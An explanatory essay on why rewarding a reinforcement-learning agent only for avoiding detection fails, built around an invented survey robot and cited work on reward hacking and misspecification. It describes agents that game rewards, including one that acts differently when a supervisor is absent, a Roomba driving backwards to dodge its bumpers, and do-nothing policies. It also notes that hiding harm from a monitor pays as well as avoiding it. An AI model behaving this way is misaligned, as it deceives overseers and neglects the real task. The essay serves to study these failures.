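# Rewarding an agent only for avoiding detection: why it learns what to avoid and not what is best

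## Rewards, policies and a penalty for being detected

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings respond, and a number called the reward scores the outcome. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm changes the program's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and language models this way, and someone must first decide what the reward will measure.

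A designer who wants a robot to work unnoticed, or a language model to stop producing text that a filter flags, can use a reward that subtracts a point for each detection and measures nothing else. The agent then learns which of its options get it detected. But several options may escape detection, some useful and some useless, and the penalty contains no information about which of those does the job best. Training can end with an agent that is almost never detected but does its job badly or not at all. This happens partly because the reward leaves out how well the agent does its job, and partly because learning tends to stop early, since an agent that is seldom detected seldom receives any signal to learn from.

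### The basic terms

In an invented example, a survey robot has to photograph a nest without the animals noticing it. The agent is the robot's control program. The environment is everything the program has to deal with, including the terrain, the animals and the robot's own battery. A state is the situation at one moment, such as where the robot and the animals are and how light it is. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as driving forward, waiting or taking a picture. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it often consists of probabilities. For example, when an animal is close by, the policy might be to wait seven times in ten and drive on the other three. In practice the agent rarely sees the whole state, which includes any animals hidden from the camera behind the reeds.

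The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward. Most formulations discount it, which means that they multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calculates that with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains by reaching it sooner. A penalty reverses this effect. Detection after 17 steps reduces the return less than detection after 15, so discounting gives the agent a slight reason to delay being detected.

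The value of a state is the agent's average return when it starts there and follows a given policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. A problem can have several optimal policies, as Murphy points out, all with the same value. The definition does not distinguish between them, and a learning algorithm may end up with any of them.

A reward gives an agent less information than a teacher's correction, because it scores only the action the agent took and does not identify the right one. The agent has to try the alternatives to find out how they compare, so it must divide its attempts between actions that have brought high rewards so far and actions it knows little about. If the survey robot never enters the reeds, the learning algorithm receives no reward data about them.

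The written reward is what the designer programs and the learning algorithm receives, while the true objective is what the designer wants. The two often differ because, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) observe in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, designers fall back on a proxy that is easier to measure or optimise. Their example is a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but count clicks or watch-time. For the survey robot, an alarm call from the animals might be easy to log automatically, while somebody would have to look through the photographs to judge which are usable.

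### Five options and two ways of scoring them

To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent makes one choice among five places on each outing and receives a score at the end. Murphy classes this kind of problem as a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. The agent picks an arm, collects a reward and starts again, so discounting is not needed.

The detection-only reward is

r = −1 if the animals detect the robot, and r = 0 otherwise.

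If an option a has probability p(a) of detection, its expected reward is p(a) × (−1) + (1 − p(a)) × 0 = −p(a). This formula does not include the photographs. The designer's true objective, however, is the number of usable photographs minus 10 for a detection, so the designer would give up ten photographs to avoid disturbing the animals once.

| Option | Chance of detection | Usable photographs | Expected written reward | True objective |
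|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clearing | 0.9 | 10 | −0.9 | 1 |
| B, stream | 0.4 | 8 | −0.4 | 4 |
| C, reeds | 0.02 | 9 | −0.02 | 8.8 |
| D, ridge | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| E, stay at the charger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reeds score highest on the designer's true objective, at 8.8. Under the written reward they rank below both the ridge and the charger, because the animals notice the robot in the reeds one time in fifty. The charger ties for first under the written reward but scores lowest on the true objective, below even the clearing, where the animals notice the robot nine times in ten.

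The five options make ten pairs. The written reward ranks five of those pairs in the designer's order and reverses four (the reeds against the ridge, and the charger against each of the clearing, the stream and the reeds). It ties the ridge with the charger, so no amount of training on it can separate them.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a similar case, in which a cleaning robot earns reward for not seeing any messes and might simply close its eyes. The survey robot that stays at the charger also avoids the bad signal without doing its job, but it really does leave the animals undisturbed. It does everything the written reward covers, without fooling the detector.

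A bad option is one that the designer wants to rule out because it leads to detection too often. In the example, the clearing and the stream are bad, and any cut-off between 0.02 and 0.4 gives the same labels. Every other option is acceptable, which here means the reeds, the ridge and the charger. Both labels depend only on detection, so the charger is acceptable even though it scores lower on the true objective than either bad option. The best option is the one that scores highest on a stated objective.

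Which location is best depends on the objective and on how heavily it weights detection. Under the detection-only reward, the ridge and the charger are jointly best, while under the true objective the reeds are. If each detection subtracts w photographs from the score instead of ten, the clearing scores 10 − 0.9w, the reeds 9 − 0.02w and the ridge 5. The reeds win for every w between about 1.14 and 200, so the designer doesn't need to get the figure of ten exactly right. A designer who barely minds disturbing the animals should send the robot to the clearing, and one who would give up more than 200 photographs to avoid a single disturbance should send it to the ridge. No weight makes the charger better than the ridge.

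### Three failures that look alike from outside

After training, the designer might find that the robot goes to the ridge every morning and brings back five photographs, when it would have taken nine in the reeds. This could have come about in at least three ways.

The written reward may be wrong even when the learning algorithm works correctly. Under the detection-only reward, for example, the ridge scores 0, which is the maximum. A mismatch between the written reward and the true objective is called reward misspecification, and it means that a policy can do well on the reward without doing well on the objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict test, under which a reward is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. The detection-only reward fails this test on half of the ten pairs.

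Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three types. A designer may give the right concerns the wrong weights, replace one measure of a concept with another, or measure the right thing over too narrow a range, as when a city monitors traffic speed only on its highways. Their example most similar to the detection-only reward is a simulated epidemic. The true reward balanced economic, health and political effects, but the written reward left out the political ones. Large trained models imposed restrictions earlier than small ones, which kept infections under control but had harmful political effects that the written reward did not count.

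Reward hacking occurs when optimising the written reward leads to poor results on the true objective. Misspecification makes this possible but not certain. Pan and colleagues deliberately built nine misspecified rewards, and the true reward dropped in five of the nine cases.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this condition by calling two rewards a hackable pair if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Its example is a household robot with three equally important rooms to clean. If the owner rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, some differences between policies disappear, but no preference is reversed. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone ranks above cleaning the other two rooms together, which is the wrong order. In the survey robot's case, the tie between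 the ridge and the charger hides a difference, while the preference for the charger over the reeds is a reversal and makes the pair hackable.

Hackability is only a possibility, and as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it leaves open whether the trained policy does good or harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares the outcome with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving in which the written reward and the true reward rise and fall together. Under its definition, hacking occurs when training on the written reward leaves the agent with a lower true reward than the base policy earned, so a merely mediocre result need not count.

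Suppose the survey robot's base policy picks each of the five options equally often. This policy earns 3.76 on the true objective. The true and written scores have a correlation of about 0.42 across the options, so the detection-only reward qualifies as a reasonable proxy. A trained robot can get a perfect written score by settling on the ridge, where it earns 5 on the true objective, or at the charger, where it earns 0. Only the robot at the charger has hacked the reward, since it does worse than the base policy on the true objective. The written reward does not affect which of the two the designer gets.

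The reward may instead be right and the learning incomplete. If the designer had used the true objective as the written reward, the reeds would be optimal under both, but the robot might still sit on the ridge because it tried the ridge early, found it better than its average outing and went there more and more. Murphy notes that a correct reward can be hard to optimise, especially when it is zero for almost every action and the agent rarely receives feedback. Middling rewards cause a different difficulty. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, which raise or lower the probability of actions according to the reward that followed them. It proves that when the agent starts out more likely to choose a mediocre option than the best one, the mediocre option can gain probability and delay learning for an arbitrarily long time. The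 proof covers simplified policies that respond to a single situation, as the survey robot's does.

In the last history, the reward is sound and the learning is complete, but the behaviour carries over badly to a new place. Perhaps the robot trained at a site where the reeds lay east of the charger and learned to drive east. At the next site the ridge lies to the east, and the robot climbs it without slipping. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the partner and kept collecting penalties, even though the reward had been correct throughout training. The agent could still get around obstacles,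 unlike in a plain breakdown, which occurred when the researchers turned its view upside down and it just got stuck. A wrong reward and bad transfer can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes.

A detection-only reward can cause trouble even when the agent's environment stays the same, either because the reward is wrong or because learning is incomplete. These problems call for different remedies. Longer training or a better algorithm can cure incomplete learning but not a wrong reward. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn that a very good algorithm may find a solution far from the intended one when a poorer algorithm would have stayed closer to it. They cite a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped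 the red block over instead of stacking it.

The two failures can offset each other. A survey robot that stops learning while it still prefers the reeds has a written score of −0.02, just below the maximum of 0, and a true score of 8.8. Training it to the optimum would raise the written score by 0.02 but lower the true score by 3.8 if the robot moves to the ridge, or by 8.8, to 0, if it moves to the charger. A designer who knows the best attainable written score can at least tell which failure is occurring, since a robot that already scores 0 has nothing left to learn from this reward.

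## What a detection penalty leaves undecided

Suppose the agent always learns a policy that scores as high as the written reward allows. Any remaining failure must then come from the reward. A short proof shows how much a detection-only reward leaves undecided.

### Every undetected policy is optimal

Let Dₜ equal 1 if detection occurs at step t, and 0 otherwise. The reward at that step is −Dₜ, so the value of a policy π is

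V(π) = −[P(D₀ = 1) + γP(D₁ = 1) + γ²P(D₂ = 1) + …]

where each P is the probability of detection at that step when the agent follows π. Probabilities are never negative, so V(π) cannot exceed 0. A policy that never leads to detection makes every term 0 and reaches this maximum, which makes it optimal. If at least one such policy exists, no other kind is optimal, because any chance of detection at any step pushes the value below 0.

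The unpunished set contains the options or policies that never incur the penalty. For the survey robot, these are the ridge, the charger and every way of alternating between them. A robot that goes to the ridge with probability q and otherwise stays at the charger has a written value of 0 for every q, but it scores 5q on the true objective. Perfect learning could therefore produce a robot that scores anywhere from 0 to 5 on the true objective.

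Increasing the penalty from −1 to −1,000 multiplies every option's value by 1,000, so their ranking stays the same. Replacing the penalty with a bonus of 1 for each day without a detection doesn't change the ranking either. The expected reward for option a becomes 1 − p(a), where p(a) is the probability of detection, and a robot that stays at its charger undetected gets the bonus every day.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar limit for linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "detection never happens". When neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, such a condition can only divide policies into those that meet it and those that do not, so it cannot put three policies in order. The survey robot's penalty can do slightly better because chance is involved. It ranks the stream, where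 the chance of detection is 0.4, above the clearing, where it is 0.9. But it does not distinguish between policies that are never punished.

### Useless but unseen

The simplest gap in the written reward is that it scores the ridge and the charger equally. Staying at the charger is a do-nothing policy, which avoids the penalty by not attempting the task. Agents also stand still in several of the experiments described later.

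In practice, the do-nothing policy may score higher than useful policies, rather than tie with them. If the animals noticed the robot on the ridge once in a thousand outings, the ridge's value under the written reward would be −0.001, and staying on the charger would be the only optimal policy. Most useful work carries a small risk of detection that a robot can almost entirely avoid by never leaving its charger.

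A milder form of the same problem can arise when designers do reward the task. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) considers rewards that add a weighted safety bonus to the task reward, and warns that large weights can lead to policies that are "safe because they do not achieve the goal". A detection-only reward gives the task no weight. If the survey robot earned just 0.001 per photograph in addition to the detection penalty, the ridge would be worth 0.005 and the charger 0, so the reward would favor the ridge.

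### Best but slightly risky

That tiny reward would not send the robot to the reeds. The robot would gain 0.009 there for photographs but lose 0.02 for detection, so the reeds would still rank below the charger. The option the designer likes best carries a small risk of detection, and the written reward includes nothing to offset it.

Over 100 outings, the reeds yield an average of 900 usable photographs and two detections, which scores 880 on the true objective. The charger yields no photographs and no detections. The written reward totals −2 for the reeds and 0 for the charger, so a perfect learner chooses the charger and gives up all 900 photographs to avoid two detections.

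To choose the reeds, the robot needs a reward that weighs photographs against detections. The reeds score highest under a wide range of weights, as the earlier comparison showed, but the detection-only reward gives photographs no value.

Skalse and colleagues call one reward a simplification of another if it turns some preferences into ties, keeps existing ties and reverses no preference. Of the two gaps, a tie between the ridge and the charger would fit this definition, but ranking the charger above the reeds would not. In another version of their household robot example, the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. A reward of 1 per room ignores these differences without reversing any preference. If the last room is worth 3, however, the same reward ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning only the last, although the owner would prefer the last.

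Their rule of thumb is that a designer can safely leave out details if, together, they matter less than any detail that remains. The detection-only reward falls far short of this test. The difference in detection between the reeds and the charger is worth 0.2 photographs to the designer, while the difference the reward leaves out is worth nine.

### Harmful but unseen

So far the penalty has followed every time the animals notice the robot. Real detectors miss things. If h is the chance that the agent does harm, and d is the chance that the detector registers the harm when it happens, then, ignoring false alarms,

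rate of penalty = h × d.

Halving either h or d halves the penalty, so the agent earns the same reward for doing less harm as for hiding more of it.

Suppose the survey robot's penalty depends on a microphone that listens for alarm calls. At the stream the animals notice the robot four times in ten, but the running water drowns out nineteen calls in twenty, so the penalty rate is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. In the quiet reeds the animals notice the robot only twice in a hundred times, but the microphone picks up every call, so the rate is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The written reward is now the same in both places, although the stream is worth 4 to the designer and the reeds 8.8. If the robot could block the microphone completely, even the clearing would be in the unpunished set.

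A poor detector also changes which improvement raises the reward most. Lowering h by a small amount x raises the expected reward by xd, while lowering d by x raises it by xh. In the clearing, h is 0.9, and d is 0.2 because the microphone catches one call in five. Cutting the chance of disturbing the animals by 0.1 therefore raises the robot's expected reward by 0.02, while cutting the chance that the microphone registers a disturbance by 0.1 raises it by 0.09.

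*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this gap called the absent supervisor environment. An agent walks across a grid to a goal, where it earns 50 points, and loses 1 point for every step. A shortcut runs over a yellow tile. If the agent steps on the tile, it loses 30 points when a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. Each episode has a 50% chance of including a supervisor, and the agent can see whether one is present. The researchers also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, which subtracts the 30 points whenever the agent steps on the tile, whether or not a supervisor is present. To do well on this score, the agent has to take the long way round every time.

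If the shortcut saves k steps, taking it while the supervisor is absent gains the agent k points of reward but lowers its hidden score by 30 − k points. The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each run. Both learned to collect high rewards by using the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, and so had poor hidden scores.

Unlike a detection-only reward, this one rewards the agent for reaching the goal and penalizes delay. Standing still would therefore have been a bad policy, and the result isolates the failure of detection. A heavier punishment would not have helped, because the agent could see when no punishment was possible. If the agent could not tell whether the supervisor was present, it would lose 15 points on average by crossing the tile, and the longer route would score higher whenever it added fewer than 15 steps. Leike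 and colleagues suggest a similar approach, random inspections, which they compare to the panopticon, a prison design in which the inmates always feel watched. As a real-world parallel to the agent's behavior, they cite the diesel emissions scandal, in which some cars behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

Leike and colleagues accept that judging an agent by a score it never sees can seem unfair, but they argue that such situations are likely to arise in practice. They also point out that the problem does not correct itself, because an agent gains nothing by finding a fault in its reward, whereas it would gain reward by coping better with a change in its surroundings.

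An anecdote about a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has the same structure. Its owner connected it to a neural network and set up a reward that encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on its back. The anecdote includes no measurements, so we don't know whether it hit the furniture more or less often than before. But driving backwards brought d close to zero regardless of what happened to h. The reward for speed favored moving over staying parked, which would also have avoided the bumper penalty.

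The same reasoning applies when a monitor checks a language model's output, because the model is penalized no more for harmful text that the monitor misses than for harmless text.

### When the reward signal itself may be wrong

A learner might try to allow for a faulty detector by treating its readings as evidence about the harm rather than as the thing to minimise. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, work out when this can succeed. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. They measure the agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than it could have if it had known the facts from the start.

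Their first result is that no agent can reliably do well without some assumption about the corruption. The proof pairs each possible world with its mirror image. Suppose an agent sees a reward of 1 on the ridge and 0 at the charger. In one world these readings are correct. In the mirror world the true rewards are 0 on the ridge and 1 at the charger, and the corruption swaps them. The agent receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1 per step, which means the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy possible.

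The problem can persist even when corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues make assumptions that favour the agent: only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and most states have a decent true reward. They still construct cases in which both an ordinary agent and one that explicitly tries to maximise the true reward do almost as badly as possible. With n states that might be corrupt, the regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 out of a possible 1 when n is 10. Both agents explore and then settle in the state that looks best, but that state may look best only because its signal is corrupt. Since the agent observes a state's reward only while it is there, it gets no evidence that the reading is false.

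This suggests letting the agent learn about a state from somewhere else. For example, a supervisor could evaluate situations that the agent is not currently in. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a place known to be sound, or from more than 2q places of which at most q are corrupt, since a majority vote then gives the right answer. Under the same conditions, the regret per step of an agent that aims for true reward falls to zero over time. For the survey robot, if at most one listening post is faulty, three posts within earshot of the stream are enough to tell how often the animals call.

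Better microphones would close only the third gap. If every post records alarm calls and none counts photographs, a majority vote among the posts gives an accurate number of calls, but the ridge still ties with the charger. In the model's terms, every reading is wrong in the same way, which breaks the assumption that most states give correct readings.

### When avoiding detection is enough

An agent that learns perfectly from a penalty finds a best policy for the designer if every policy that maximizes the written reward also maximizes the true objective. When some policies escape detection entirely, this condition requires every unpunished policy to be one of the best. The survey robot's reward fails this condition on both the ridge and the charger.

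One way to meet the condition is to punish everything short of the best. If the robot lost a point for going anywhere except the reeds, and nothing for going there, the reeds would be the only optimum. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) generalize this. The designer lists one or more permitted actions for each state, then gives a reward of 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. The optimal policies are exactly those that always choose from the list. A penalty can therefore single out the best policy if the designer already knows the best action in every state, but that is usually what training is meant to find out. A detection penalty also depends on whether the animals notice the robot, not on the designer's list, and they sometimes notice it in the reeds.

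A penalty may also be enough if the poor alternatives are missing. Without the ridge and the charger, the robot would choose among the clearing, the stream and the reeds. The written reward would then rank all three places in the designer's order, with the reeds first.

This still does not make the reward safe at every stage of training. Consider a robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between the clearing and the reeds. Its written score is −0.46 and its true score is 4.9. A robot that always goes to the stream has a better written score, −0.4, and a worse true score, 4. If training moved from the coin toss to the stream and stopped there, it would have raised the written score and lowered the true one, even though both rewards have the same optimum. Skalse and Abate therefore mostly use a stricter standard, under which a reward expresses a task only if it puts all policies in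 the right order. They argue that the learning algorithm may never find the optimum in a complex environment, so the order of the suboptimal policies matters too.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies that choose actions by probability, a written reward and the true objective can avoid reversing each other's preferences only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The result still holds among policies that come close to the best written score. For a finite list of policies, however, a useful simpler reward nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction, excluding lists whose policies all lie on one line when plotted by how often they visit each state and take each action. The simplest example is a list of two policies, where any reward that ranks one above the other must either agree with the true objective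 or contradict it.

A designer may aim for less than the best policy. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) let a task be a set of acceptable policies and distinguish two ways a reward can mark out that set. In the strict version, all acceptable policies have the same value, and every other policy has a lower one. In the looser version, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

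By the looser standard, the detection-only reward picks out the reeds, the ridge and the charger, whose values of −0.02, 0 and 0 all exceed the stream's −0.4. By the strict standard, it picks out only the ridge and the charger. So the penalty expresses the task correctly if the designer would be content with any of these three places, but not if the designer wants the best of them, because it specifies only the set of acceptable places.

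An ordinary reward, which depends only on the current state and action, cannot single out some sets of acceptable behaviors. Suppose the survey robot works for two days and should spend one on the ridge and one in the reeds, in either order. The reward on the second day depends on where the robot goes but not on where it went the day before. If both acceptable schedules earn the maximum, M, they earn 2M between them. The two unacceptable schedules, ridge twice and reeds twice, consist of the same four visits rearranged, so they also earn 2M between them. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M and is optimal too. Abel and colleagues give an equivalent example and another in which an agent must always move in the same direction across a grid.

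To measure how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets. A suitable reward existed more often under the looser version than under the strict one, and less often as the acceptable policies grew more different from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

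They tried this algorithm on a small grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The usual reward is +1 for reaching a flag and −1 for falling into a fire. Their set contained two policies that were extremely cautious near the fire. With the reward that the algorithm designed, the agent quickly learned one of the two. With the usual reward, it learned a slightly different policy, because that reward made other policies optimal. The penalty for falling into the fire was not enough to specify how cautious the designer wanted the agent to be near it.

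Some inexpressible sets are no loss. One example in Abel and colleagues' paper requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce, and on that view two policies that differ only in an unreachable state are equally good. For the harder cases, the designer can let the state record what the robot did the day before, or use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of policies that do not involve chance, some combination of rewards can mark out that set, but the designer still has to decide which policies belong in it.

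### Why late detection costs less than early detection

Sometimes avoidance is the whole task. In an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, quoted in a Stack Exchange post, an agent has to keep a pole balanced. It receives −1 when the pole falls and 0 the rest of the time. The designer only wants the pole to stay up, so a policy that never drops it fully solves the task.

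The example also shows that discounting can give an agent a strong incentive to delay a penalty. If the only failure comes after K steps, the return is −γᴷ, which moves towards 0 as K grows. With γ = 0.99, the return is about −0.90 for a failure after 10 steps, about −0.37 after 100 steps, and between −0.01 and 0 after 500 steps. An agent that cannot balance the pole forever therefore learns to balance it for as long as it can, as the designer wants.

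The same incentive can favor delaying detection over getting work done. Suppose one survey robot takes ten photographs in the clearing before the animals notice it at step 100, while another wanders for 500 steps without taking any and is then noticed. The second robot gets the higher return because its penalty is discounted more. If some policy avoids detection altogether, discounting does not change which policies are optimal, since every optimal policy has value 0 for any γ above 0. Discounting matters when detection is unavoidable or the agent has not yet learned to avoid it.

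The discounted penalty can also be interpreted as a probability. If the episode continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise ends, the chance that it lasts K steps is γᴷ. So if each run counts only its first detection, the expected penalty equals the probability that detection comes before this random end. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) similarly interprets a discounted safety score as the probability of finishing an episode without a violation.

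Maximising that probability is different from maximising the chance of never being detected. Suppose that one policy has a 20 per cent chance of detection after the first step and is safe from then on, while another leads to certain detection after 200 steps. With γ = 0.99, the first policy has a value of about −0.20 and the second about −0.13, so the discounted reward ranks certain detection above an 80 per cent chance of never being detected. Raising γ to 0.999 reverses this ranking, but the second policy would rank higher again if its detection came late enough. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves more generally that, when the designer does not know the environment's transition probabilities, no translation into discounted rewards can guarantee that the optimal policies will also be optimal for the original safety goal, even if the rewards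 may depend on a record of earlier events.

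## Learning by crossing options off

A perfect learner ends up choosing an option from the unpunished set, but a real one must first find out which options are in that set. The simplest method is to allow every option at the start and cross off each one that leads to a penalty. Options the learner has never tried therefore remain allowed.

Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, develops the theory of such a method, which he calls A-learning. The agent receives only a yes-or-no aversive signal, with no numerical rewards. It counts as optimal if, from some point on, it always avoids that signal.

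In A-learning, the agent sees features, which are true-or-false facts such as "tall grass ahead", rather than the full state. Its memory is a list of feature-action pairs, each of which permits one action when one feature is present. The agent may take any action that at least one of the present features permits.

1. Put every possible feature-action pair on the list.
2. Place the agent in a start state. If the list permits no action there, restart.
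3. Let the agent take any permitted action. The environment responds with a new state, which may be unpredictable.
4. If the action drew an aversive signal, or if the new state is blocked (the list permits nothing there), delete the pairs that join this action to the features of the state where the agent took it. Then restart.
5. Otherwise, continue from the new state.

The rule about blocked states lets the algorithm delete actions that lead to trouble only later. Suppose the survey robot can drive into a gully where every way out disturbs the animals. Over several trials, the algorithm deletes each action that leads out. The gully is then blocked, and the next time the robot drives into it, the algorithm deletes the action of driving in. The restarts matter because an agent stuck in such a place could not otherwise return to the point where it went wrong. Ameloot gives the example of a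 robot that is stuck in a pit and may need a supervisor to lift it out.

A-learning never restores a pair it has deleted. Ameloot defends this with an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 5 for a long run of uses, then −10 for an equally long run, and so on. He simulated Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's worth, with runs of 800 uses and a fixed step size. Its estimate for the second action kept swinging up and down. A-learning would permanently delete that action at the first aversive signal. That is sensible if even one bad outcome is unacceptable, but the survey robot's designer would accept two detections in 100 outings to the reeds.

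### What survives the deletions

A strategy, in Ameloot's sense, is a set of state-action pairs that permits at least one action in the start state. Permitted actions never draw an aversive signal, and they lead only to states where the strategy also permits at least one action. An agent can therefore follow a strategy indefinitely. For the survey robot, going to the ridge is a strategy, staying at the charger is another, and so is permitting both.

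The list can only shrink, and it is finite, so at some point it stops changing. Ameloot proves two things about this final list:

- If a start state has a strategy, the final list still permits some action there.
- If the final list permits some action in a start state, then every later trial from that state avoids both aversive signals and blocked states.

To prove the first result, suppose the algorithm deletes part of a strategy, and consider the earliest such deletion. An aversive signal cannot have caused it, because a strategy's actions never produce one. A blocked state cannot have caused it either, because the strategy permits an action in the next state and the algorithm has not yet deleted any of the strategy's pairs. So the whole strategy survives. The second result holds because an aversive signal or a blocked state in a later trial would cause another deletion, but the list has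 stopped changing.

The theorem doesn't rank the surviving pairs or limit how long the deletions take. There is also no test for whether the deletions have finished. A robot has about a 13 per cent chance of visiting the reeds 100 times without the animals noticing it, so a long period without detection doesn't prove that no more pairs will be deleted.

A robot that stays at its charger every morning satisfies the theorem from the start. It never draws a signal, so its list never changes and still permits all five options, even the clearing. Ameloot describes fairness conditions that rule out such runs. One requires an agent that keeps returning to the same situation to keep trying every action its list permits there. The theorem holds with or without these conditions, since an agent that explores less has fewer chances to get into trouble.

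### Deleting the best option

Each morning, the survey robot chooses at random among the options it has not yet crossed off. It usually crosses off the clearing first, then the stream, then the reeds. The table gives its average scores per outing at each stage.

| Options still permitted | Written reward | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | −0.264 | 3.76 |
| B, C, D, E | −0.105 | 4.45 |
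| C, D, E | −0.007 | 4.6 |
| D, E | 0 | 2.5 |

The written reward improves with each deletion, but the true objective improves twice and then falls below its starting point, because the last deletion removes the reeds. The algorithm deletes the reeds at the first detection there, however many good outings came before it. On average this happens on the fiftieth visit. By then the robot goes to the reeds about one morning in three, so the last stage takes about 150 outings.

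If the ridge and the charger were unavailable, no strategy would exist, because each of the three remaining places carries some risk. A-learning would eventually delete all three and leave the robot with nothing it was allowed to do.

Ameloot acknowledges that avoidance alone may not be enough. He suggests bringing reward back as a "softer ranking mechanism" among the permitted actions, with avoidance taking precedence. A reward for photographs would then send the robot to the ridge instead of the charger, a gain of five photographs a day, but the robot would still avoid the reeds. Another option is to build the job into the signal, as Ameloot does in a navigation task where missing a deadline counts as aversive.

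### Remembering the worst outcome

An older method keeps a number for each action where A-learning keeps a yes or no. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging a policy by its worst possible total cost instead of its average. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write his learning rule in terms of rewards:

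Q̂(s, a) ← min[ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

Here Q̂(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The stored value can fall but never rise, so one bad outcome lowers it permanently.

This rule is most appealing when two policies have similar averages, because few people would risk a much worse result for a slightly better average. In one of Heger's examples, which García and Fernández reproduce, one policy averages 311 points but has a worst case of 44, while the other averages 310 and has a worst case of 310.

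The rule is too harsh for the survey robot. Under the detection-only reward, the clearing, the stream and the reeds all end up at −1, so the robot does not even learn that the animals notice it less often in the reeds. Counting photographs in the reward does not solve the problem. If the number of photographs at each place is the same on every outing, the worst cases on the true objective are 0 in the clearing, −2 at the stream, −1 in the reeds, 5 on the ridge and 0 at the charger. The robot goes to the ridge, and the reeds rank below the charger, even though the written reward is now identical to the true objective.

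Other researchers have made similar complaints. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive". García and Fernández report that Gaskett (2003) tried Heger's rule in a simulated world with a cliff and some randomness, and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. They also describe a milder criterion of Heger's, which ignores bad returns that are less likely than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5 per cent, it ignores the 2 per cent risk in the reeds, and the reeds become the best choice with nine photographs. But under the detection-only reward, the same threshold would only raise the reeds to 0, level with the ridge and the charger.

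### Q-learning that starts at zero

Ordinary Q-learning has no list of deletions, and it estimates averages, not worst cases. Even so, it behaves much like A-learning when its estimates start at 0 and no reward is above 0. Its rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new outcome moves the estimate. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest estimate.

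With these starting values and rewards, no estimate can rise above 0. An estimate of 0 can drop only if the agent receives a penalty or if every action in the next state already has a negative estimate. A-learning deletes a pair under the same two conditions. Later good outcomes can bring a negative estimate closer to 0 but never back to 0, so a greedy agent won't choose that action while another action's estimate is still 0.

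Suppose the survey robot breaks ties by taking the option listed first in its program, and the options are listed from A to E. It keeps going to the clearing until the animals notice it, which takes an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, tries. It then makes an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 tries at the stream and 1/0.02 = 50 in the reeds. After an average of about 54 tries, it moves to the ridge and stays there forever, so it never tries the charger.

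If the program lists the options from E to A, the robot stays at the charger on its first morning, receives 0 and does the same every morning afterwards, so it never learns about the other four places. The order in which the programmer happened to list the options determines whether the designer gets five photographs a day or none.

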